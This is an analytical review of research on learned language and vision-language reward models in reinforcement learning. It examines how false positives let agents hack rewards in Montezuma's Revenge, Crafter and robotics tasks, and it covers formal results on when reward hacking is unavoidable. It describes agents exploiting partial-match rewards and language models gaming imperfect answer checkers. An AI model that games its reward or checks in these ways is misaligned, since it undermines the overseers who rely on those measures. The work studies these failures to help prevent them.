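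Huang and colleagues then use a condition called pessimism. A heuristic is pessimistic if, in every state, some action exists for which the immediate reward plus γ times the next state's heuristic is at least h(s). Then h never exceeds Ṽ*, so B₂ is zero or negative and only B₁ matters. A single over-estimate can break the condition. If h(s) is above the true value, and the heuristic is not above the true value in the states that follow, no action meets the condition at s. B₂ can then become positive, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it may reinforce itself, because the agent goes to states where the heuristic is too high and meets more over-estimates there.

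A small example shows the asymmetry. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, with a task reward of 1 on the third step of the right route. The true values along that route are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Next to the start is a dead end that the agent can enter but never leave. If the heuristic is correct everywhere, the right route is worth 0.81 in the modified problem and the dead end is worth 0. Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the dead end a value of 1. Staying there gives a reward of 0.45 per step, which totals 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82 under the modified discount factor of 0.45. The dead end is now worth more than the right route, so the best policy for the modified problem never finishes the task. If the heuristic is instead 0 everywhere, the agent gets no guidance, but finishing is still best because the right route is worth 0.2 and the dead end 0.

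The size of the error also matters. If the dead end had a value of 0.5 instead of 1, it would be worth 0.41 and would not harm the best policy. Withheld rewards matter too, because B₁ rises with each under-estimate on the best route, although Huang and colleagues write that false negatives "maintain" the upper bound. In the example, the limit on the bias rises from 0 with a perfect heuristic to 0.61 with one that is zero everywhere.

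A more serious flaw is that Huang and colleagues treat pessimism as roughly the same thing as never over-estimating, when it is a stricter condition. An example is the three-step route with the dead end removed and the agent allowed to stand still. The heuristic correctly gives 0.9 after the first step, but the reward model fails to recognise the next state and gives it 0. No state is over-estimated, yet standing still after the first step earns a reward of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 each time, or 0.74 in total, while going on to finish is worth only 0.45. The false negative therefore makes waiting forever the best policy in the modified problem.

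The paper's own method of building h from a VLM can violate the same condition. It assigns a positive value to states that fulfil an instruction and 0 to the states in between. The condition fails at a state that fulfils an instruction if several unrewarded steps come before the next such state, even if the VLM never makes a mistake.

Huang and colleagues need another assumption to get from language to values. They reason that if an agent is rewarded for an instruction it has not fulfilled, it must be farther from the goal than the reward implies, because it will have to go back and fulfill the instruction properly. This is true of the key, which the agent needs to unlock the door, but not of the ladder in the same room, because an agent in their 2023 experiments found a shortcut and never climbed down the ladder. A false positive for the ladder instruction could therefore be a fair estimate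 of how close the agent is to the goal.

The result shows little about learning speed. How fast the agent masters the modified problem is part of the regret, which Huang and colleagues leave to the learning algorithm and don't analyse. They infer faster learning from a smaller bound on the bias, but only by intuition. A looser bound allows worse performance but doesn't imply it. The proof does show that a single over-estimate can be enough to make a dead end the best choice, and that an under-estimate in the wrong place can do the same. Only experiments can settle how often either happens with real reward models.

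## Tests of a reward model before training, and why they miss loopholes

Before training an agent, researchers usually test the reward model on recorded behaviour, some of which fulfils the instruction and some of which doesn't. These tests have turned up many false positives, but they are much worse at showing that a reward model has no loopholes, because the agent tries things during training that nobody recorded.

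### Why a match score pays for half a task

In their 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" and gets a high reward for picking up the tool. A toy version of cosine similarity shows how this can happen. Suppose the two parts of the instruction have embeddings t and m, which are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the whole instruction has the embedding t + m. If the agent only picks up the tool, its behaviour has the embedding t, and the similarity is

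t·(t + m) / (‖t‖ ‖t + m‖) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

An agent that completes k of a task's n parts gets √(k/n) of the full score, so half the task earns 71 per cent and four parts out of five earn 89 per cent. The order of the parts doesn't affect the score, because m + t is the same vector as t + m. An agent told to turn off a machine and then repair it would get the full score for repairing it first and then turning it off.

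Real networks learn their embeddings rather than simply adding up the parts, but the result can be close to a sum. Huang and colleagues argue that compact embeddings of sentences and images are largely insensitive to order. These embeddings are also too sensitive to shared words. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ in one word and lead to completely different states, yet their embeddings may be close together. Negation causes the same problem, since "do not climb the ladder" contains all the words of "climb the ladder".

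Smooth reward scores add to the problem, as Huang and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper. A gradually rising score can guide an agent towards the goal, but it can also reward the agent for stopping halfway. Splitting instructions into smaller ones helps only partly, because an agent can half fulfil even a short instruction like "cut down the tree" by cutting down something else.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes the general problem as compression. A reward model reduces a goal with many aspects to one score, so behaviours of very different quality can get the same score. But compression can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect judge would also return a single number, 1 for done and 0 for not done. A score like 0.7 causes trouble because it could mean either that the agent has done most of the task or that it has finished and the reward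 model is uncertain.

### Altered videos and instructions

To test for these weaknesses, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of gameplay and instruction and altered one side of each pair so that the two no longer fully matched. They reversed the video frames or put "do not" in front of the instruction. They also joined two clips and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side or cut off part of it. Separately, they reworded some instructions without changing the meaning, which should not affect the score.

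The pairs came from Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and a Minigrid task in which the agent has to visit objects in a set order across several rooms. In all three, the reward models gave the spoiled pairs high similarity scores. Huang and colleagues present the scores in charts, not as numbers.

In this test, a high score seems fair when the instruction was shortened but the video was not, because the agent did what the remaining instruction asked and then something else. Some reversed videos show things no agent could do, such as falling upwards. The swapped and shortened videos are better evidence, because an agent can easily do things in the wrong order or stop after the first part.

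The same paper also includes an ordinary test on held-out pairs. The reward models came in two designs. One, based on PixL2R, sees only the latest frame. The other, called ELLM-, sees several frames and is a variant of a method by Du and colleagues. Both used CLIP, and ELLM- also came in a version with X-CLIP, a similar model for video. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 80,000 pairs each for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They then set a threshold meant to let at least 90 per cent of true matches through, and measured precision, the share of rewarded pairs that really match:

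| Reward model | Crafter | Minigrid | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, several frames | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| CLIP, latest frame | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| X-CLIP, several frames | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Recall, the share of true matches that get a reward, was between 0.95 and 0.98 throughout, and the better models for Crafter also seemed to give almost no false rewards. Yet agents trained with the CLIP models did worse in Crafter than agents with only a curiosity reward. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar situations that agents get into during training.

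The precision of 0.98 may be too high. In the same results, the several-frame model has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85 in Crafter. With a recall of 0.97, that would imply a precision of about 0.76. Averaging the figures in different ways might explain the mismatch, but the paper doesn't say.

Even if the 0.98 were correct, it would be a poor guide to precision during training, because precision depends on how common successes are. Suppose half the test pairs are true matches. A precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 then mean that the model rewards about 2 per cent of the mismatches. Early in training, perhaps only one clip in 1,000 fulfils the instruction. Out of 100,000 clips, the model would correctly reward 97 and wrongly reward about 1,980, so its precision would fall to 5 per cent even though its judgement was no worse. Unfamiliar situations would add further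 errors.

### Yes-or-no judges and recent benchmarks

Newer reward models can answer a question about a whole video, which should help with order and negation. *VLAW* uses one with four billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, to decide whether a robot has completed its task. Its developers labelled 40 attempts by hand and compared the labels with the model's plain yes-or-no answers:

| | Model answered yes | Model answered no |
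|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 15 | 7 |
| Robot failed | 8 | 10 |

The model accepted 8 of the 18 failures, and these made up about a third of everything it accepted. False positives dropped significantly once the developers required a probability above 0.8 for "yes". A stricter threshold only turns acceptances into rejections, so it can't recover any of the seven missed successes and may add to them. With only 18 failures in the sample, the stricter judge's true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 15 per cent even if it had rejected them all.

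Larger tests on other tasks also find that judges are too generous. *OSReward* (2026) evaluates models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. On OSWorld, a set of such tasks, 88 per cent of the judges' errors were false positives. When attempts ran to more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57, and the share of failed attempts judged successful rose from 0.20 to 0.37. *OSReward* attributes this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete. However, varying the number of screenshots from 1 to 16 changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no clear trend, so supplying more may not solve the problem.

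Longer attempts matter here because shaping is most useful for long tasks. Shaping also requires judging unfinished work, which even people agree on less. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), agreement with human labels was consistently lower for the process than for the outcome.

Judges can also change their verdict for irrelevant reasons. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave VLMs the same robot behaviour with differently worded versions of the same instruction. Rewording alone changed the progress scores substantially and sometimes changed the verdict from failure to success. Rewording the prompt also changed what agents learned with *Motif*. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) points to a similar weakness in some reward models trained on large sets of robot demonstrations. These models misjudge a scene when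 it looks different but means the same.

Such errors can rank a failed attempt above a successful one. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave two out of five for an opened drawer in *RoboReward*, but five out of five to a robot that had failed to open one. An agent trained on these two scores would learn not to open the drawer.

Benchmark labels may also be wrong. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an expert rechecked 30 high-quality attempts from AgentRewardBench, a collection with human labels, and found eight false positives. In one, the agent had to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured with a mobile screenshot. If human labellers accept such a partial match, a reward model that also accepts it will look accurate.

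### When better scores trained better agents

Two papers from 2023 found that tests before training can be informative. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four sizes of CLIP on the kneeling task. They compared each model's scores with human labels for a set of images using the EPIC distance, which measures how different two reward functions are. For tasks with a goal state, it reduces to √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the labels. The distance shrank steadily as the models got larger.

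Agents trained with the three smaller models never learned to kneel, while those trained with the largest succeeded every time. So the test ranked the models sensibly but didn't predict which of them would be good enough to train an agent. Rocamonde and colleagues call for independent monitoring of agents that learn from automated feedback, and leave robustness to optimisation pressure for future work.

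A high correlation can also hide rare errors. Suppose half the images in a test set show the goal, and a reward model scores every image correctly except one in 1,000 of the non-goal images, which it gives full reward. The correlation is 0.999 and the EPIC distance is 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent could still earn full reward forever by staying in one of the misjudged states.

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents in a simulated house and on simulated Android phones. CLIP compared each image with descriptions of the goal and of other goals, and the agent got a reward of 1 if the right goal was clearly the best match. Larger models did better on recorded attempts and trained better agents. The agents' true reward rose with the CLIP reward, although a gap remained. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward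 hacking within their training budget.

Each attempt ended as soon as the agent got its reward, which removed a common loophole. The agent couldn't collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly within one attempt, as it can when a model rewards similarity at every step. The agent could still have learned to end every attempt with a false positive, so the result is evidence that these models were fairly accurate on the behaviour the agents found. It is weaker evidence about tasks with many intermediate rewards or about longer training.

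There is similar evidence for more recent models. RoboReward 8B was trained on failures as well as successes. *Better reward models for robots* reports that a robot trained with it to open a drawer succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 90 per cent with rewards from people. *VLAW* raised the average success rate on five robot tasks from 46 to 87 per cent, even with an imperfect judge. The judge only chose which simulated attempts the robot should imitate, and the robot also learned from real successes, so it was under less pressure to find the judge's mistakes than an agent that maximises the score directly.

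### What a sample of old behaviour can miss

The argument that a fixed reward model is hard to check in advance runs as follows:

1. A check before training can only use behaviour that already exists, such as demonstrations, the failures of earlier agents, or examples that testers have made up.
2. Training produces behaviour that wasn't in the sample.
3. Training makes any behaviour that earns reward more frequent, including behaviour that earned it by mistake.
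4. So a false positive that is too rare to show up in the check can become most of what the agent does.

Suppose a reward model wrongly rewards 0.1 per cent of failed attempts. Testers examine 500 random failures. The probability that they find no false positive is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

People who test a reward model before training will probably conclude that it is fine, even if it mistakenly rewards one failed attempt in 1,000. If the agent then makes 100,000 failed attempts during training, about 100 of them will earn the mistaken reward even if the agent learns nothing from them. In practice the agent does learn, so the rewarded behaviour becomes more common. If each round of training doubles the odds of that behaviour, it will go from one attempt in 1,000 to about half of all attempts in ten rounds.

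Adding more checks raises the chance of finding a rare error only slowly. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that occurs in a fraction f of failures, testers need about 3/f random checks. An error in one in 1,000 failures takes 3,000 checks, and an error in one in 100,000 takes 300,000. The agent in the example would have a 63 per cent chance of running into the rarer error during training, while 500 checks would have a 99.5 per cent chance of missing it. To find such errors by random sampling, testers have to check roughly as much behaviour as the agent will produce.

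These figures apply to training only if the failures there resemble those in the test, and over time they will resemble them less. Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards behaviour that was rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. *VLAW* reports a related problem with its world model, a network that predicts video of what will happen when the robot acts. After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations alone, the model predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. When the developers added recordings of the robot's own attempts, it made this mistake only once. This shows how badly a network can misjudge failures when its training data contains few of them, although the world model isn't a reward model.

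Many of a reward model's errors may be out of the agent's reach. For example, an agent can't exploit full marks for a strange image that the robot's camera will never record. This may be part of the reason that Baumli and colleagues saw no hacking. But it is hard to know in advance which errors are out of reach, because an agent can reach more situations as it learns. An untrained agent that can barely walk won't reach a distant room with a misleading picture on the wall, but a half-trained one may.

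Instead of sampling at random, testers can also collect examples of the errors that reward models tend to make, such as accepting half-finished tasks, wrong objects and wrong orders. If this makes the error in the example 20 times as common in the test set, 500 checks will miss it only about once in 24,000 tries. Targeted tests are worth doing, but they only find the kinds of loophole that somebody has thought of. Finding a type of error also doesn't guarantee that it can be fixed. Huang and colleagues mention in one version of their 2024 paper that they used manipulated pairs as negative examples in fine-tuning, and the false positives persisted.

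A complete list of false positives would let testers identify every loophole that earns more reward than finishing the task. They would still have to train an agent to learn whether it gets stuck on a loophole that earns less, because that depends on how the agent explores and how hard the task is. If the problem appears only then, they can revise the reward during training.

### Formal results on ruling out reward hacking

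Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can increase the proxy return while reducing the true return. They proved that if an agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial and gives every policy the same return.

A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for every action in every state. Each weight is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting less. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither is trivial, some small shift in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that shift.

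Suppose a proxy reward gives 1 for finishing a task, 0.1 for doing half of it and 0 for doing nothing, while the true reward gives 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. One policy finishes in 5 per cent of attempts and otherwise does nothing, so it gets an average of 0.05 under both rewards. Another finishes in 4 per cent and does half the task in the other 96. Its true return is lower, at 0.04, but its proxy return is higher, at 0.04 + 0.096 = 0.136. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though it gives ten times as much reward for finishing the task as for doing half of it.

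Potential-based shaping passes the test because it preserves the whole ranking. The theorem also doesn't apply if the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. If its only policies were to finish the task, do half of it or do nothing, the proxy in the example would be unhackable. But a neural network can vary its action probabilities continuously, so this exception is little help in practice.

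The theorem therefore rules out any general guarantee for a learned reward that gives even a little credit for partial matches. The theorem is also very strict. In the example, always finishing is the best policy under both rewards, and an agent that explores well might easily learn it.

*Correlated Proxies* offers a weaker but more practical guarantee, for an agent that stays close to a base policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the steps that the base policy takes. If r is positive and gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward over those steps, then

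true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's. It is 0 if both do the same things equally often, and it grows as the new policy does more of what the base policy rarely did. The proof splits the proxy into the true reward and an error that is uncorrelated with it. The agent can gain from the error only by moving away from the base policy, and χ² limits how much it can gain.

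With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.63. But if the agent spends all its time on a behavior that made up one in 1,000 of the base policy's steps, χ² is 999, and the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is above 14. If the base policy never did it, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

In sparse-reward tasks, a base policy that never finishes the task gets a true reward of zero at every step, so the correlation r is undefined. The guarantee therefore requires a base policy that sometimes succeeds, but shaping rewards are most useful when no such policy is available.

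## Controlled experiments with deliberately flawed rewards

When an agent fails with a learned reward model, it is hard to tell why. The model may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, missed the right behaviour, or failed to interpret the game's cartoon graphics. Some researchers therefore replace it with a reward they program themselves, using the game's internal record of where the agent is and what it has done. They can then train otherwise identical agents on a perfect version of this reward and a version with a single flaw.

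### Three reward rules for the same instructions

Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. One was the room with the key and the locked door. In another, the agent has to wait for laser gates to switch off and run past them to a gem. In the third, it climbs ropes and jumps over a skull to reach a torch. For each instruction, Huang and colleagues defined in advance the sequences of actions and states that fulfil it. They then programmed three rules:

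- **Full matches only:** the agent gets 1 for completely fulfilling an instruction, and only in the right order.
- **Partial matches:** the agent also gets 0.5 for meeting some of an instruction's conditions. The order of the instructions still matters.
- **Order ignored:** the agent can also earn the rewards for later instructions before it has fulfilled the earlier ones.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues described the rule for partial matches more concretely. The agent gets a small reward for coming within a set distance of the target spot, so it can earn this reward while falling off a nearby cliff.

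The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm, and an exploration bonus called random network distillation (RND). RND trains one network to predict the output of another, whose random weights never change. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens, and the agent gets a larger bonus when the error is larger, which encourages it to visit new places. The baseline agents received this bonus and the task reward but no language reward.

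Each version had ten training runs per room, with different random seeds and up to 20 million frames per run. The score is roughly the share of training attempts that ended at the goal, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher. The percentages in brackets give the share of runs that reached the goal:

| Language reward added to the baseline | All rooms | Key room | Laser room | Torch room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
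| None | 0.550 (100%) | 0.633 (100%) | 0.201 (100%) | 0.817 (100%) |
| Full matches only | 0.608 (100%) | 0.571 (100%) | 0.433 (100%) | 0.821 (100%) |
| Partial matches | 0.183 (73.3%) | 0.165 (70%) | 0.225 (50%) | 0.161 (100%) |
| Order ignored | 0.051 (16.7%) | 0 (0%) | 0.152 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Real learned reward | 0.069 (16.7%) | 0 (0%) | 0.174 (40%) | 0.033 (10%) |

Rewarding partial matches cut the average score to a third of the baseline's, and also ignoring the order cut it to less than a tenth. Both drops are statistically significant. No rule ignored the order while still requiring full matches, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm ignoring the order does by itself.

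None of the ten agents trained with the order-free rule ever got out of the key room. A map of their movements shows that they kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, walking left to the locked door without the key. The exploration bonus alone was enough to solve this room in every baseline run, but it didn't get these agents away from the door.

The agents would have earned more by finishing the task, because Huang and colleagues set the rewards so that a partially matched attempt always totals less than a full one. The loophole therefore leaves learning stuck on behaviour that doesn't maximise reward. Their comparison leaves out discounting, but discounting can't explain the behaviour at the door. An agent that has collected the reward there can still fetch the key, and since none of the rewards are negative, continuing can't reduce its return.

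### Agents that got stuck and agents that were only slow

In the laser room, agents rewarded for partial matches averaged slightly higher scores than the baseline (0.225 against 0.201), but only half of them ever reached the goal. If the failed runs count as zero, the successful ones averaged 0.45, about as much as agents rewarded only for full matches. The reported spread of the scores is consistent with this reading. The false rewards therefore seem to have made half the runs fail while doing little harm to the rest.

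In the torch room, all ten agents rewarded for partial matches reached the goal, but they scored 0.161, compared with 0.817 for the baseline. The false rewards severely slowed learning there but didn't stop it. Some of the failed runs in the other rooms might also have succeeded with more than 20 million frames.

The harm probably depends on the language reward's weight. Huang and colleagues weighted the task and language rewards three times as heavily as the exploration bonus. With a language reward weight of zero, every agent would be a baseline agent, so a small weight should do less damage, but it would also reduce the help that an accurate reward could give.

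### The learned reward beside the programmed ones

Huang and colleagues also trained a real reward model, a classifier that predicts whether a stretch of play matches a sentence. It combined a pretrained language encoder with networks for images and object detection, and was trained on about 5,000 annotated clips. To train it on partial matches, they replaced verb or noun phrases in correct instructions with others from the dataset. Some of the altered instructions made no sense, such as one to kill the ladder. One version of the classifier had a precision of 67 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent.

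With the learned reward, only 5 of the 30 runs reached the goal. The agents moved much like those rewarded for partial matches, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that their simulation captured the real model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the learned reward did worse than the partial-match rule in all three rooms, so it may have had other problems too, including the true matches it missed.

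In the key room, agents with a perfect language reward, given only for full matches, learned significantly more slowly than the baseline. The baseline agents had found a shortcut, jumping straight to the rope, while the language reward favoured the longer route down the ladder. Even an error-free language reward can therefore slow learning if the instructions describe only one of several good routes.

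Language rewards looked much better when the baseline learner was weaker. PPO without the exploration bonus failed in every room, but with the full-match reward it reached the goal in every run and scored 0.287. That score matches the result for the key room, so it probably comes from that room alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that weak baselines explain much of the earlier success of language rewards.

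In the laser room, the full-match reward more than doubled the baseline score. The reported p-value for this improvement is 0.99, apparently because the significance test was only for harm. The real learned reward scored below the baseline, and six of its ten runs failed, so the paper's statement that language rewards sped up learning in this room is true of the full-match reward but not of the learned one. The paper also describes the room as easier than the other two, but it was the hardest for the baseline agents, possibly because the laser gates require waiting, which a bonus for visiting new places doesn't teach.

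Huang and colleagues suggest that a flawed language reward may still be worthwhile when exploration is dangerous or when a task consists of repeated actions and exploring brings little benefit. They also expect false positives to do less harm when the agent has fewer actions to choose from.

### Less detailed instructions

People often leave things out of instructions because they expect the listener to fill them in. Huang and colleagues simulated two kinds of omission. In one, they skipped intermediate steps, so the agent got no reward between one landmark and a later one. In the other, they removed one type of information, such as actions, which reduces "climb down the ladder" to little more than "to the ladder".

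Skipping steps made no significant difference to how fast the agents learned. Removing a type of information slowed their learning and made the results more variable. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because an agent can work out a missing step from the steps around it, but has no common sense to help it fill in a missing type of information.

Skipping a step withholds a reward the agent could have earned, much like a false negative. Removing the actions loosens the conditions for a reward, so the agent may be rewarded for behaviour that the full instruction would have ruled out. The result is therefore consistent with withheld rewards doing less harm than mistaken ones, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

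### False positives against false negatives

Huang and colleagues tested this idea directly in 2024 and also gave an argument about convergence that reaches the same conclusion. They started from a programmed version of the PixL2R reward that detects every subgoal in the instructions. To create false negatives, they removed x per cent of the rewarded states. To create false positives, they kept all the correct rewards and added one-off rewards of 0.1 at locations covering x per cent of the map. False positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did. They show the size of the drop only in a chart, and conclude that false negatives "may be less detrimental".

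The same x produces different numbers of errors, because it is a percentage of subgoals for false negatives but of locations for false positives. Suppose a room has 8 subgoals worth 1 each and 1,000 locations, and x is 25. The agent with false negatives loses 2 rewards and can still earn 6. The agent with false positives can earn all 8, plus 250 mistaken rewards of 0.1 each, which together are worth about three times as much as the subgoals. An agent might then earn more by roaming the room than by finishing the task, a possibility the 2023 experiment had ruled out. But small one-off rewards scattered over a map work somewhat like an exploration bonus, so they could also help an agent that would otherwise stay near the start.

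Huang and colleagues also cite the three-rule experiment as evidence that false positives do more harm than missed successes. They treat the baseline as a language reward that misses everything, and its score of 0.550 is far above the scores with false positives. But the baseline agents also had the exploration bonus. Without it, PPO failed in all three rooms, and adding accurate language rewards was enough to fix this in the key room. A reward model that missed everything would leave that agent failing there. Huang and colleagues caution that in very sparse tasks, an agent may have little else to learn from if the reward model misses its few successes.

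### Evidence from other kinds of training

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target position. They compared false positives and false negatives at the same error rates by turning either negative rewards into positive ones or positive rewards into negative ones with a fixed probability. The arm still learned when the reward missed a very large share of its successes, but performance fell sharply as false positives became more common.

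The average reward can't explain this difference. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and errors occur with probability p. With false positives, the average reward is 1 for success and p for failure. With false negatives, it is 1 − p for success and 0 for failure. The gap between success and failure is 1 − p in both cases.

What differs is the number of errors. When failures far outnumber successes, the same error rate produces many more false positives than false negatives.

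If reaching the goal ended the attempt, frequent false positives could also make never finishing more rewarding than finishing, as in the earlier example of hopping near the skull. Lin and colleagues assume in their analysis that the arm keeps collecting rewards at the target, which removes this incentive.

Their algorithm also got correct rewards by relabelling goals, which means treating a position the arm had reached as if it had been the target. Lin and colleagues relied on this for a reward that is positive only when the camera image exactly matches the goal image. Such a reward has no false positives but misses nearly every success. With relabelling, the arm learned about as well as it did with the true reward, though Lin and colleagues would expect every reward to be negative without relabelling. Relabelling made false negatives tolerable, as the exploration bonus did in Montezuma's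 Revenge.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the effects of false negatives and false positives on language models trained with a checker that marks answers as right or wrong. It holds J constant, where J is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. This is the same gap in average reward as in the robot example. At J = 0.3, accuracy after training was 15.98 per cent with only false negatives and 14.64 per cent with only false positives, a small difference in the expected direction. Accuracy improved steadily in every setting with a positive J and fell when J was negative.

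*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studies language models that generate their own rewards, for example by treating their most common answer as correct. With the total amount of error held equal, false positives did much more harm than false negatives, and errors tied to the model's own behaviour did more harm than unrelated errors. If a model's most common answer is wrong, that answer still earns the reward, and training makes it more common.

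This helps explain why false positives in language-based shaping can be so damaging. An agent can't learn where to go from random errors, because they are equally likely in every wrong place. But if it is rewarded every time it approaches a locked door, it can learn to return there. Even so, a consistent error isn't always exploitable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on imperfect checkers for language models, describes training on short Python problems with tests that let some wrong programs through. The mistaken rewards raised the training score, but they didn't become more common over 800 training steps or change accuracy on new problems.

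False negatives can be systematic too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that they slow early learning and lower final performance, and that learning can stall when a checker rejects correct answers across a whole domain. Models sometimes find a way around the fault, as when one checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

The clearest evidence that false negatives can do serious harm comes from imitation learning. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) trained agents to follow instructions such as "go to the yellow key" in a simple grid world. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called a discriminator learns to tell the agent's attempts from an expert's demonstrations, and the agent earns more reward for attempts that look more like the expert's. The discriminator has to label even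 successful attempts as the agent's work, so it learns to give low scores to successful behaviour. These false negatives increase as the agent improves and succeeds more often.

To measure the damage, Żołna and colleagues used the game's true reward, which the agent never saw, to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples. With about 2,000 demonstrations of going to an object, the success rate rose from 52.3 to 99.5 per cent. On a harder task, placing one object next to another, it rose from 26.9 to 66.7 per cent with the smallest set of demonstrations. With the largest sets, the baseline already succeeded on at least 94.9 per cent of attempts, so there was less room for improvement.

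In one attempt to avoid false negatives, Żołna and colleagues trained the discriminator only on expert demonstrations, pairing some with the correct instruction and others with a wrong one. This worked better than the baseline when demonstrations were scarce. But on the placement task with the largest set of demonstrations, success fell from 94.9 to 53.1 per cent, apparently because the agent exploited false positives from a discriminator that had not been trained on its behaviour. Success rose to 99.6 per cent when they added a second reward from a network trained to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones.

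## Training runs with learned language rewards in games and robotics

Training runs with real learned reward models make it hard to separate the causes of a failure, but they can show whether agents run into a model's errors in practice.

### Why a low score isn't enough

*SOLE-R1* (2026) trains robots with a video-language model as the only source of reward, and sorts failures by whether the model rated them as successes. If it did, the agent hacked the reward; if not, the agent had too little signal to learn from. Agents trained with general-purpose VLMs such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly by hacking. Agents trained with the specialised SOLE-R1 model more often failed because its rewards were too flat or noisy.

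All the models in the comparison missed brief events and misread partly visible objects. They also gave moderate progress scores when objects were close together or lined up but the robot hadn't finished the task, which is a typical partial match.

Either kind of failure can produce a task score of zero. Rocamonde and colleagues, for example, got a success rate of zero on two of the poses they tried to teach a simulated humanoid with CLIP. They suspect that standing on one leg may be physically impossible because the robot's feet are round. The other pose was standing with crossed arms, which they think CLIP can't tell from ordinary standing. If so, the agent could collect nearly the full reward by standing normally.

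### Language rewards in three games

In their 2024 study, Huang and colleagues trained agents on the rewards of two fine-tuned CLIP models, PixL2R and ELLM-. The agents played Montezuma's Revenge with a list of 97 instructions, and Crafter with a fixed list that led to mining a diamond. In Minigrid, they had to touch at least three objects in the right order in a grid of nine rooms. The main comparison was with DEIR, an agent that gets a bonus for unfamiliar observations and no language reward. All the agents learned with PPO:

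| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| PixL2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

The averages combine games with very different results. PixL2R scored 78 per cent below DEIR in Minigrid but only 18 per cent below it in Montezuma's Revenge.

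The score comes from Crafter and combines the success rates s₁ to s_N on the separate subtasks:

score = exp((ln(1 + s₁) + … + ln(1 + s_N)) / N) − 1

With success rates in per cent, an agent that always completes one of two subtasks and never the other scores √101 − 1 ≈ 9, while an agent that completes each half the time scores 50. The score therefore favours agents that can do a bit of everything. Huang and colleagues don't give the units for Montezuma's Revenge. If they are also percentages, an agent that always fulfilled three of the 97 instructions and none of the others would score 0.15. All six agents would then score about that, and the best and worst would differ by less than one instruction. The agents trained for only 8 million frames on a game that takes about a billion to master.

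The comparison with plain PPO is more revealing than the one with DEIR, because a reward model that never gave any reward would leave PPO's score unchanged. A lower score therefore means the language reward harmed the agent. In Minigrid, PixL2R halved PPO's score. ELLM- also scored lower there, but its results varied so much (19.4 ± 10.1) that the difference could be chance. In Crafter, both language rewards lowered the score by more than a third. Language rewards also harmed DEIR, which was already exploring well. In Minigrid, adding PixL2R cut DEIR's score from 55.5 to 17.3.

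### What the agents earned rewards for

Huang and colleagues checked what the reward models were rewarding by marking on maps of Montezuma's Revenge where agents received language rewards, with larger circles for larger rewards. The circles covered large parts of the room instead of clustering at the places named in the instructions. Agents even received rewards for falling off cliffs. Huang and colleagues also found that agents tended to settle on the easiest actions that earned a reward, such as moving in one direction, and neglected those that needed good timing.

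The maps show that false positives were common during training. They are weaker evidence that the agents sought out these false rewards, because an unskilled agent would fall off cliffs anyway, and a map of its rewards would look much the same. The maps from the experiment with programmed rewards add a little evidence that agents did seek them out, because agents rewarded for getting near the right spot went to dead ends, including fatal falls, more often than agents with the perfect language reward.

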